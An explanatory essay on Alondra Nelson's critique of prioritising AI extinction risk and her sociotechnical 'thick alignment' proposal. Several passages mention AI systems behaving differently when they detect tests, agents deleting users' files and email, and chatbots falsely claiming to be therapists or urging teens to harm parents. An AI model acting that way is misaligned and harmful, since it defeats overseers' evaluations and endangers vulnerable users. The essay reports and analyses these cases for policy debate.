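# Alondra Nelson on existential risk and sociotechnical AI safety

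## Alondra Nelson and the 2023 dispute over AI risk

Alondra Nelson is an American sociologist of science who led the White House science office for most of 2022 and oversaw its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that sets out five protections for people affected by automated systems. Since leaving government in 2023, she has argued that the danger of human extinction should not come first in AI policy, and that AI companies should not decide alone what AI safety means. She places that danger, which she does not deny, on a range that also includes discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, and she holds that safety must cover civil rights, accountability and the public's say in what AI is for.

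Nelson's work on human genetics led her to big data, and from there to AI. She studied anthropology as an undergraduate and later wrote about race and medicine in books such as *Body and Soul* (2011), on the Black Panther Party's fight against medical discrimination, and *The Social Life of DNA* (2016). In Nelson and Green's *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a University of Oxford podcast, she recalled that to write about sickle cell anemia she had to learn the genetics and the history of the field as well as what was happening in the affected communities.

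Nelson joined the faculty of the Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, in 2019. From 2021 to 2023 she also served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where she was the first person to hold a post for "science and society", according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson*. She performed the director's duties from February to October 2022, according to the dates in the University of Oxford's *Alondra Nelson*. She has since sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, so she has taken part in the safety agenda she criticizes.

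### Terms

In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A virus that someone designed with an AI's help and that killed nearly everyone would count. A wrongful arrest after a bad face-recognition match would not, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that some researchers also use "existential" for threats to a particular person or community.

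Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify because it can only play chess; a superintelligence would have the same lead in biology and law. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark gave the usual argument that superintelligence is possible: the brain is a biological computer, and people can build other computers that are much smarter.

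AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm from AI. Much of this research is about technical ways to control advanced models. For example, testers may try to get a new model to explain how to make a weapon, so that its developer can block the answer before release.

Alignment, a large part of that field, means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, explained the difficulty by comparing AI systems to corporations in *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, a Democracy Now! broadcast of June 1, 2023. Society wants corporations to make useful goods but cannot simply dictate that, so it lets them maximize profit within the law, and they may find loopholes or influence the law itself. An AI system might likewise follow an instruction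 literally without doing what people meant.

A sociotechnical approach considers a technology together with the people, institutions, incentives and power around it. In her conversation with Green, Nelson gave the example of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where well-meaning innovators filled schools with computers. According to research she recalled, the students did not feel cared for. They believed they had been given laptops and iPads because nobody cared enough to give them teachers. An evaluation that checked only whether the laptops worked would have missed how the students felt.

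### The two public warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT without advance notice in November 2022, and some schools banned it in response. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark leads, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers by March 29, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 30,000. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

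The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the second warning on May 30, 2023. Its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of twenty-two words, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ..." Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and had recently quit Google to speak freely. The heads of the leading companies also signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

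The brevity was deliberate. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said a menu of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message. The signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Bengio had also signed the pause letter, whereas Hinton thought stopping development was infeasible. The statement is therefore good evidence that many of the people who knew the technology best took extinction seriously, but it does not show how likely they thought it was, since a person who put the chance at one in a thousand could have signed as readily as one who put it at one in two.

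### Present harms and future catastrophe

Both documents angered researchers who had spent years working on harms that AI systems were already causing. On the June 1 broadcast, Tawana Petty, policy director of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against discriminatory AI, said that the mostly white men now raising the alarm had not listened to earlier warnings from many women, including Nelson and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. Her examples of harm were discrimination in medicine, police surveillance of protesters, and false arrests in Detroit after face-recognition systems picked out the wrong person. She agreed that some cooperation was needed, but said that companies, not the people working on ethics, had held it back by shutting down their ethics departments and dismissing people who warned of existing harms. Emily Bender, a computational linguist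 at the University of Washington, went further that week, accusing AI executives of crying "monster" to distract people from practices such as data theft and heavy energy use.

Tegmark replied that he supported everything on Petty's list but rejected the choice between those issues and extinction risk. He said that nobody should stop preventing cancer because it distracts from preventing strokes, and that the other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. Bengio said the accusation of indifference was false in his case, because he had been working since 2016 on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles on ethics and social justice in AI. He added that the regulation needed in the short term would reduce all of these risks.

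Tegmark's comparison settles less than he wanted, because cancer and stroke researchers do compete for money, and Petty's complaint was partly about who gets a hearing. People can measure whether talk of extinction draws attention and funds away from present harms, and Bristow and colleagues list this among the contested claims that researchers should test. Petty's colleagues did warn earlier, and about something else, but that has no bearing on whether Hinton's warning is correct.

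Bristow and colleagues think that the root disagreement, or one of them, is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Those they label "Alignment" generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, if the technology keeps advancing. Those they label "Ethics" think this is impossible or has a negligible chance of happening in the foreseeable future. Much else follows from that disagreement, including how urgent each side considers the matter and how far it trusts the other's motives. People can also differ over whom to help first. Somebody who wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, will give great weight even to a small chance of extinction. Somebody who thinks that those already worst off have the first claim on help may accept that extinction is possible and still start with a welfare applicant whom a faulty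 system has turned away.

Ethics researchers complain that Alignment researchers assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, come from a narrow and privileged set of backgrounds, and help companies by making their products sound powerful. Alignment researchers complain that they get insults ("fearmongering", "religion") instead of arguments, and that nobody yet has a method for ensuring that a very capable system's goals are compatible with human ones.

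Bristow and colleagues set out these two portraits in order to knock them down. Even the labels are misleading. "Near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will be around for as long as anyone can foresee, and "long-term" is a poor name for failures of control that may do serious damage within a decade. People in both camps distrust the technology companies and want stronger regulation. And plenty of participants fit in neither: those who want AI development to go faster, say, or supporters of freely available models, or regulators in poorer countries. Opinions on whether AI companies have too much power, or whether there is a global race at all, do not divide neatly along the same line. Bengio, with his signature on both warnings and a long record on ethics, is an obvious misfit. (The paper is an essay with examples, not a survey, and its authors withheld some references to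 protect individuals. It shows that the two-camp picture leaves people out. It cannot show how many.)

The dispute has continued since 2023. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, attacked a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted with Tegmark as a guest. The stereotype would not have predicted a left-wing senator as Tegmark's ally. Six months later, Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduced an interview with Gebru by asking whether the apocalyptic story about superintelligence is a marketing scheme.

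### Nelson's working group

Petty had fairly counted Nelson among the people who warned about present harms, but her own account of her position was broader. Three weeks before the extinction statement, Stening (2023), in *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype, White House work*, asked her about the fears that bad actors would get hold of AI and that a superintelligent system would subjugate or kill people. She said the two were related and spoke of "a spectrum of risks", while treating superintelligence as an open question.

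In the same year she started the AI Policy and Governance Working Group with colleagues from industry, Google DeepMind in particular. She told Green that legislators in Washington were following news stories about warring tribes of AI researchers who agreed on nothing, and that they could not tell where to turn for expertise. So she brought together people who were very concerned about existential risk, people who thought mainly about AI's possibilities, and people who worried about harms already happening, along with former policymakers who knew what a government could actually do.

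By December 2025, the named members of the Institute for Advanced Study's AI Policy and Governance Working Group included Hendrycks, whose center had released the extinction statement, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute that had published the pause letter. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury, both known for auditing AI systems for bias and other faults, were also members. The presence of Hendrycks and Tallinn suggests that Nelson does not dismiss worry about extinction.

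The group's first paper, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023), appeared on June 12, thirteen days after the extinction statement. The signers asked the government to encourage or require developers to test their systems before and after release, to open systems to qualified outside auditors, and to promote common standards for disclosure. They listed bias, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and misuse together as things to test for. The signers, including Raji and Chowdhury, also raised a characteristic worry of the safety field, that existing tests could not yet give credible assurance about highly capable systems because such systems can increasingly detect what testers are looking for and change their behavior.

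A second paper, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023), followed on September 30. The members advised the UN to build on existing institutions before creating new ones, and suggested work on biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as on human rights and privacy. They also described the risks on the horizon as "neglected", whereas the signers in June had called the hazards on the horizon "uncertain". The list of signers had changed and now included Tallinn, though nothing in either paper shows that he was the reason for the new wording.

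Bristow and colleagues cite the group's recommendations as an example of how the two camps can find common ground. The agreement is limited, however. Members sign in a personal capacity, Hendrycks signed neither 2023 paper, and the signers did not estimate the chance of extinction or say how to divide money or attention between present and future risks. They agreed on oversight tools that both sides can use, which is easier than agreeing on the most serious risks.

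### Main statements

Nelson's main public statements on AI from 2023 to early 2026, apart from the working group's papers, are these:

- May 8, 2023: interview with Stening for Northeastern University's news service
- May 11, 2023: conversation on the podcast The Tent (2023)
- Mid-2023: interview with Ravi Agrawal of Foreign Policy, soon after the extinction statement
- October 2023: statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation
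- February 2025: "Three fallacies", remarks at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which she later discussed on Reimagining the Internet's *Alondra Nelson, Biden’s Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*
- March 16, 2025: interview with Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*
- By February 2026: *The mirage of AI deregulation*, an essay in the journal *Science*
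- February 2026: the Oxford podcast with Green on thick alignment, her name for a broader approach to alignment
- February 24, 2026: the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a podcast

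## Her case against putting extinction risk first

Nelson made her case in pieces, over several years and to different audiences. Put together, it has five premises:

1. In May 2023 she told Stening that AI's risks form a spectrum, and that the danger of someone misusing a system is related to the danger of people losing control of one.
2. In the same interview she said that "the jury is still out on superintelligence", because it is unclear what the word means or how anyone would know that a system had got there.
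3. On October 24, 2023, Nelson (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, said that AI systems were already harming people and that the harms might get worse.
4. She also told Stening that she wanted to push the scientists who said they could not control AI to use their brilliance to shape it.
5. In the Oxford conversation, which Nelson and Green recorded in 2025, she said that releasing a product and then warning of extinction had made the public distrust AI.

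She concluded in the Senate that "now is not the time to pause" and that Congress should pass laws instead. Her five premises are reasons for ranking the risks differently, and a person can accept all of them and still believe that AI might kill everyone.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Stening raised two fears with Nelson, bad actors and a hostile superintelligence. Nelson added a third case, in which someone who is no "autocratic mastermind" is just messing around with a powerful tool and causes harm without meaning to. Such an accident has something in common with both fears. Her spectrum of risks also included false information, copyright and job loss, which she thought could change how society is organized.

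She gave a more concrete version in the spring of 2026, when the hosts of 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #9* asked how much she worried about an AI that got out of control, made a biological weapon or took over defense systems. She began with government databases. According to news reports, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had been combining records that the Privacy Act of 1974 keeps apart. She then asked listeners to imagine an autonomous system that had data about everyone in the world and was constantly evaluating it and making decisions. She noted that AI agents had already wiped people's hard drives and deleted their email without being sentient or wishing anybody ill.

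This is a plausible way for a civil liberties problem to turn into a loss of control, and it supports her claim that the two are related. But related risks can need different remedies. A criminal law may deter a person who fears prison, but it has no effect on a system that acts against its developer's wishes. A test that a company must pass before selling a model comes too late if the model causes trouble in the laboratory. Placing risks on a spectrum also doesn't settle which to address first, just as a doctor with one free bed must still choose between a patient with a cold and one with pneumonia, even though both have respiratory infections.

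### Superintelligence without a definition

Nelson was right that superintelligence had no agreed threshold, but it's less clear why that should make it a lower priority. The risk of extinction depends on whether a system can do particular things, such as design a deadly virus or resist being switched off. Researchers can test for those abilities without agreeing on what counts as superintelligence.

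She seems to have come to hold a similar view. She told 99% Invisible that she was "not at all invested in the name", whether people said superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do most mental work about as well as people). She preferred "advanced AI" and said there were significant concerns about it.

Her doubts also come from the history of technology. When the host of Reimagining the Internet asked how she dealt with people who sincerely believe that AI is unprecedented, she answered that a scholar of technology knows this isn't true. People have often said that a new technology would change everything for everyone forever. That history is a good reason to discount a sales pitch, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a warning of catastrophe, because some new technologies have been as dangerous as people feared. Nuclear weapons gave a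 few governments the means to kill a large part of humanity, and the many overrated inventions before 1945 would have been a poor guide to how dangerous nuclear weapons would be.

### Known harms and a small expected-loss sum

The harms Nelson listed for the senators included wrongful imprisonment, refused mortgages, displaced workers and threats to elections. Some are much better documented than others, but AI systems have certainly hurt people. She later cited a New York City chatbot, built for nearly a million dollars to guide small businesses through city rules, that gave advice on how to skim workers' tips and discriminate against tenants.

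Even if AI's present harms are certain and extinction is not, it takes another premise to conclude that the present harms should come first. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that present harms will do damage equal to 100,000 deaths over the next ten years, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. The expected loss from each outcome is its probability multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause.

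| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Compared with the 100,000 from present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 8,000 times as many |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800 times as many |
| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | the same |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | less than a tenth |

On these figures, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, say one chance in a thousand, should still worry about it more. Counting future generations would strengthen that conclusion.

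The table compares the size of the two problems, but a government also has to ask what its money would achieve. Suppose a program would prevent a tenth of the present harms, the equivalent of 10,000 deaths. To do as well, the same money spent on extinction risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 800,000. It might do far better, but it might also do nothing if the methods researchers develop on today's models fail on the models that could cause extinction.

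The usual reply is that nobody has a firm basis for any number in the left-hand column. An engineer can estimate how often a jet engine fails because thousands of them have flown, but there is no such record of civilizations that built a superintelligence. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above ten percent. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, endorsed another writer's rudely worded charge that Hubinger had made the number up. The ranking depends on whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, so a person can get the ranking he wants by choosing the number.

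That is a fair objection to anyone who presents the sum as a measurement. But it doesn't show that Nelson's ranking is right, because one in a million has no firmer basis than one in ten. A government that spends only on present harms is acting as though extinction is very unlikely or nothing useful can be done about it, even if no official has estimated the chance. Nelson also reasoned from shaky forecasts herself. She opened her Senate statement with a prediction that AI could replace 300 million full-time jobs and raise world output by seven percent, and called these "possible numbers".

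Her ranking is easier to defend on other grounds. A man jailed because of a false face-recognition match has a claim on his government, and that claim is no weaker because someone estimates that extinction would do more harm. Courts and agencies also know roughly what to do for him and can soon see whether it worked, which nobody can do with efforts to prevent extinction.

### Whether builders can control what they build

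Nelson told Stening she was "a little skeptical" when Turing Award winners said they had no power to control AI. She said these people had worked at the edge of human knowledge. She wanted to take them as seriously as possible, and also to push them to create a future in which everybody thrives.

As a prediction about control, this is weak. Developers do not write a modern AI model line by line. They set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve, and nobody decides what most of those numbers mean. People can be very good at making something that they don't understand. Bakers leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. (They also controlled their bread fairly well, so ignorance of the mechanism does not prove that control is impossible.)

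Nelson meant it partly as a prediction. She told Stening she believed that researchers would eventually understand the technology and "get a handle on it", and that she did not find arguments to the contrary very persuasive. By the autumn of 2024 she was talking mostly about responsibility. In *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson*, a talk at the University of Virginia, she coined the phrase "algorithmic agnotology" for what she called a learned ignorance among AI's makers. Agnotology is the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. When creators say they have no idea how their systems work, she said, the answer is acceptable only if racing ahead in the market is all that matters. In her account, a company learns just enough to make the product run and then releases it. Public research agencies then spend money finding out how it works, which leaves less for other research.

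This claim holds even if control turns out to be impossible. A drug company that did not know the lethal dose of its own pill would not be excused by admitting it. But if makers have a duty to control what they build, and they can't, then they should stop building it. Nelson did not draw this conclusion in 2023, and it is close to what the pause letter asked for.

Pressure on individual scientists may not achieve much. Gilman reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed but kept building because of competition. If Marks is right, a scientist who stops just falls behind those who continue. That is a good argument for Nelson's other demand, that Congress set rules for everybody.

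Her 2023 prediction about control had also not come true by September 2026, in the opinion of some of the people working on it. Hubinger, who works on alignment, said that month that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Gilman. This is a statement of belief, and people who think about a danger all day may overrate it. But researchers who thought they could control the technology would be unlikely to say this, and developers have yet to show that Nelson's confidence was justified.

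### Distrust and distraction

In the Oxford conversation, Nelson criticized "well-meaning scientists" as well as companies. She said they had released a powerful product and announced that it could make everyone extinct and that they would not pause, without any idea how this would affect the public. Citing the Pew Research Center and the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey of public trust, she told Green that distrust of AI was high and growing in countries such as the United States and Britain, partly as a result.

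Those surveys show that people distrust AI, but they can't establish why on their own, because ChatGPT and the extinction warnings arrived within about six months of each other, while employers and public agencies were also using more AI. Nelson said the warnings had unleashed fears about jobs, health care and children's mental health, but a parent who has never heard of superintelligence can still worry about a chatbot that discusses suicide with teenagers. In March 2025, she had given Hendrix a simpler explanation, that many AI products had not earned people's trust. The warnings also spread worldwide, but the distrust she described was concentrated in the West.

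Her account may still be right in part. An experiment could test it by showing the warnings to some people and not to others, then measuring their trust in AI. The closest published work instead tests whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and reported the results in *PNAS* in 2025. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with.

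This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people can worry about only so much at once. It is weaker evidence about legislators and foundations, who have a fixed number of hearings and dollars. It also does not bear on Nelson's own claim, since people could grow more distrustful of AI without forgetting about discrimination.

Green said she had seen fear and a lot of distrust in her work with communities, where people who used technology every day without knowing much about how it works were absorbing news about existential threats. That fits Nelson's account. But Green also described people who could not get past an automated system to make a doctor's appointment, which would make people distrustful even without any talk of extinction.

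Even if warnings were proven to cause distrust, they could still be true. Nelson considers distrust harmful because people who distrust AI will not adopt its good uses. But if the danger is real, some of that distrust is warranted. Her criticism applies best to executives who warn of extinction while selling the product. When Roman Mars, a host of 99% Invisible, remarked that AI's biggest boosters are also its biggest fearmongers, she agreed that both kinds of talk are "about power". This criticism hardly applies to Hinton, who gave up his job at Google to speak out.

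### Laws instead of a pause

Nelson argued that the senators should legislate because the lack of clear rules made small businesses cautious and left researchers unsure where to focus and the public unsure what it could demand. She also said that regulation often leads to inventions, as when the Clean Air Act encouraged carmakers to fit catalytic converters.

These are reasons to pass laws, and they would apply equally during a pause. Congress could have passed the laws she wanted, on matters such as data, audits and discrimination, while the laboratories waited. The pause letter had also urged developers to work with policymakers on faster governance. A better argument for her position would be that a voluntary pause leaves the companies in charge, because they decide when it ends.

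Congress did not take her advice. At the University of Virginia a year later, she said the Senate had held about nine of these forums and then produced a framework that she considered the status quo with some extra research money. When 99% Invisible asked her in 2026 whether she was optimistic about AI regulation, she said she was "absolutely not" optimistic about law, though growing public resistance encouraged her.

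Meanwhile she has become more willing to talk about holding AI back. In Virginia she said she had told Sam Altman she wished OpenAI had taken another day, week or month to talk to teachers before releasing ChatGPT. She wanted verified safety tests before release, which would add some friction, though their purpose was not to slow the race. She went further on 99% Invisible in the spring of 2026, saying that before people ask how to regulate a very powerful system, they have to accept that a government could forbid a company to make or release something. She thought somebody should have the final decision on release and be able to switch a system off or limit its hours and its access to data, and that this called for federal law.

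A legal power to stop a company is compatible with what she told the Senate, since Congress would have to create it. It is a bigger demand than the pause letter's in one respect, because the power would not expire after six months. It also fills the gap in her argument about responsibility, which was what should happen when the makers of a system cannot control it.

She has also kept formal ties to safety research. Both the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) list her as a Senior Adviser, along with Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is skeptical of many claims about AI. Advisers need not agree with every finding, but her role suggests that she takes the subject seriously.

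In her own work, Nelson still starts with concerns other than extinction. *Field Theory* (Nelson, 2026), an essay for social scientists published in May, opens with AI's threats to human autonomy and judgment, and with its part in rising inequality, political instability and blurred accountability. On October 22, in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026), she spoke about who gets to build the future. She had spent eighteen months reading technology manifestos, and began with one from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel.

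## Thick alignment: safety that includes how AI is used

Nelson disagrees with the AI safety field about which risks should come first, and she also thinks its methods are too narrow for both present and future dangers. She and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argued this in a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They complained that major AI companies were "purportedly investing heavily" in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Governments were taking an interest too, and Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda was already clearly inadequate, and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

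Trust and safety staff typically handle scams, harassment and complaints from users. A company that replaces them with researchers who study future models may spend more on safety and still have nobody to help users its product has harmed. This risk is a good reason to keep the staff, but it doesn't show that the research is useless.

In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarized the editorial more mildly, as a call for more work that treats AI's risks as part of the larger social systems around the technology. That position is much easier to defend than the claim that only this approach can work.

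### From thin description to thick alignment

The "thick" in Nelson's term "thick alignment" comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle compared a boy whose eyelid twitches with a boy who winks at a friend. A thin description would mention only the movement, which looks the same in both cases. A thick description would add that one boy was sending a signal his friend would understand. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, founding professor of the school at the Institute for Advanced Study where Nelson now works, applied the distinction to the study of cultures. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, Geertz thought that researchers had to study in a remote village, not just study it, to understand it.

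Nelson spoke of "thick alignment" at an event there on June 6, 2023, a week after the extinction statement. She developed the idea in a lecture at Oxford on October 19, where she used "thin alignment" to mean the technical work of encoding values in an AI system. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding 2024), a report on a Stanford meeting that Lazar helped to organize, describes a common way of doing this. Developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, and train a second model to predict those preferences. Then they adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the second.

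This is difficult and useful work, but Nelson told Green she regarded it as the "bare minimum". In the lecture, she defined thick alignment as sociotechnical analysis of AI that uses description and context, including use cases, incentives, power and meaning. She said such analysis would "both reflect and constitute human values". The word "constitute" suggests that people may work out what they want from a technology only by arguing about it, in which case engineers have no finished list of values to encode.

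(Other writers use the same words differently. *Thin Alignment Can’t Solve Thick Problems*, an essay that draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, applies "thin" to general moral concepts such as honesty and harmlessness.)

When somebody says that a system is aligned, it helps to ask three separate questions:

- Does the system do what its makers intend?
- Would the people it affects accept that intention?
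- What happens when people actually use it?

A program that rejects every tenant who has ever sued a landlord may do what its makers intend, but few tenants would accept that goal. The laptops in New Orleans worked as intended and still left the students feeling neglected. Thin alignment mostly concerns whether makers get what they intended. Nelson wants researchers to study all three questions, preferably before a product goes on sale.

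### Chatbots and young users

Her main example for Green was young people who become "besotted" with chatbots, which in some cases led to self-harm or suicide. She said these chatbots had been aligned to some degree, since developers could put in a range of inputs and get fairly reliable outputs. But people were also using them for therapy and companionship, which she considered very human and therefore something developers could have expected.

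In *An ELSI for AI*, a column in *Science*, Nelson (2025) described several cases from that summer. The parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. It was the first known wrongful death suit against the company. A psychiatrist had found therapy chatbots that encouraged troubled teenagers to "get rid of" their parents and falsely claimed to be licensed therapists. These cases are evidence that chatbots can fail very badly with vulnerable users, but Nelson acknowledged that nobody had comprehensive data on how often AI fails, either in total or relative to its successes.

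To test a model alone, testers might write a thousand messages in which an imaginary user mentions self-harm, and count how often the model encourages the user to seek help. If it fails only once, the same failure rate would still produce a thousand bad replies a week if real users sent a million such messages in that time. The test also treats each message as if it came from a stranger, but a teenager may have been talking to the chatbot every night for six months.

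How developers train the model can make this worse. At the Stanford meeting, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that training on human preferences assumes they are stable over time and don't depend on context. A lonely fifteen-year-old might prefer the more affectionate answer every time and still end up with fewer friends.

Before release, someone taking a thick approach would also want to know who is likely to confide in the chatbot, at what time of night, and whether the company earns more when users stay longer. They would ask parents and teenagers what the chatbot should never pretend to be, and check whether anyone finds out when a conversation turns dangerous. Researchers could investigate some of this with a small group of volunteers. In *Field Theory*, Nelson noted that anthropologists and sociologists were already studying emotional dependence on AI companions.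 She warned that social scientists who wait until AI systems are entrenched will only be able to document the consequences.

These measures would not prevent every death. A teenager can lie about his age or use a model running on a private computer without the developer's safeguards. Nelson told Green that "we're not going to be able to solve this", and that she was asking people to think about the risks early and seriously.

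A company may also get worrying answers and release the product anyway. Nelson told Green that governance and regulation were needed, but that companies also had their own reasons to do better. They would not want to be known for harming people, and they needed public trust for people to adopt their products. She also said that companies sometimes say privately that they would like common rules, to avoid a race to the bottom. The argument about trust is reasonable for software that a hospital buys, but much less convincing for a companion chatbot. A user who is infatuated with a chatbot already trusts it, probably too much, and his dependence may be what makes him a good customer. By 2026 Nelson was asking for a federal law, and this problem is an argument for one.

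### An ELSI program for AI

Nelson wants AI to have its own version of ELSI, the research on ethical, legal and social implications that began alongside the Human Genome Project. The project reserved part of its budget for this research, and the US government's genome institute still funds it. *Participation at the core*, a Making Science Public blog post about her column, lists four principles in her proposal: technical projects should include ethics research, the funding should last, communities should take part, and researchers should gather evidence rigorously.

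She gave Green one example of what ELSI had achieved. Years of discussion had not stopped a Chinese researcher from editing the genes of human embryos, but the international community said almost immediately that it was wrong. (The researcher, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018.) After a suicide that may involve a chatbot, by contrast, people argue over whether to blame the chatbot or the child.

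This is an odd example of success, because the condemnation came too late for the twins. The case was also easy to judge, because one man had altered healthy embryos largely in secret and no big industry depended on defending him. Much of the argument over chatbots is about whether a particular teenager would have died without one, and earlier ethical discussion can't answer that. But it could settle who must keep the records, who investigates a death, and what a chatbot must never tell a child, which would make the later argument shorter and better informed.

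Critics of ELSI point out that scholars who receive its money depend financially on the science they are supposed to scrutinize, and that ethicists who work inside scientific projects may have little influence over how those projects are designed or directed. Both problems would probably be worse if AI companies funded the work, since a company that can cut its trust and safety team can cut its ethicists too. The genome project at least depended on public money, which gave the government some control over it.

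Nelson recognizes part of this difficulty. She told Green that genome research in the 1990s was less commercial and that its scientists felt responsible for explaining their work. *Participation at the core* adds that AI develops quickly and that its mathematics is difficult. People can picture gene editing as snipping, whereas developers set many of an AI model's priorities through calculations that are hard to picture. The public is therefore consulted mostly about uses and interfaces. The mathematics arguably matters little when deciding whether a chatbot may pose as a therapist, just as voters can set a speed limit without understanding engines. It matters more when an engineer has to turn a word like "fairness" into a formula, since several formulas may fit the word and give different results.

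### How to tell whether it works

Nelson defined thick alignment as a kind of analysis, so nobody can certify that a model is thickly aligned in the way a laboratory can report that its model passed a test. Supporters can say the analysis wasn't thick enough if a chatbot harms someone, and credit the analysis if nothing goes wrong. Because thick alignment fits either result, it gives developers little guidance on when to stop asking questions and release a product.

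Nelson gave part of an answer when she told Green that she likes to start with the outcome and "reverse engineer from there". For a companion chatbot, that outcome might be that users are no lonelier after six months than similar people who have not used it. This is worth testing because the chatbot could fail. A developer could give a random half of a waiting list access and compare the two halves' loneliness.

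She has also written a book on audits with ten co-authors. The Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* (2026), a notice about the book, says it covers the main parts of a good audit, how to interpret the results and what people can do about them. An auditor still needs a standard to judge against. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights took one from conventional safety science, which tries to keep risks below an acceptable threshold while a technology operates normally. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that sociotechnical methods have a long history in safety engineering. Air crash investigators, for example, examine pilot fatigue as well as engines, and they can count crashes. So sociotechnical safety can be measured if people agree on what to count.

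Some of Nelson's likely allies dislike this solution. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warned in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that talk of safety could reduce activists to enforcing a routine of audits and risk reports. He thought they might then lose the chance to challenge surveillance and the decline of workers' power. He argued, citing the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, that the Truman administration's "right to safety" for Black Americans had similarly turned a campaign against racial violence into a program to modernize the police.

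Chen's warning complicates Nelson's position, because the details that make thick alignment testable also make it more like the administration he fears. But an audit showing that a chatbot harms children can support a larger political demand, and activists without evidence are easier to ignore. Technical researchers aren't much better at measurement. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told the Stanford meeting that alignment researchers had no consensus on how to measure progress.

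### Failures that need technical work

Suppose a perfectly representative assembly of parents, teenagers and doctors wrote the rules for a chatbot, and everyone accepted them. The model might still follow the rules whenever it recognized a test and break them when a teenager used it at home. In June 2023, signers from Nelson's own working group raised the problem of models detecting tests. Better consultation wouldn't solve this problem. Somebody would have to design tests that the model can't recognize, or learn enough about its inner workings to predict what it will do.

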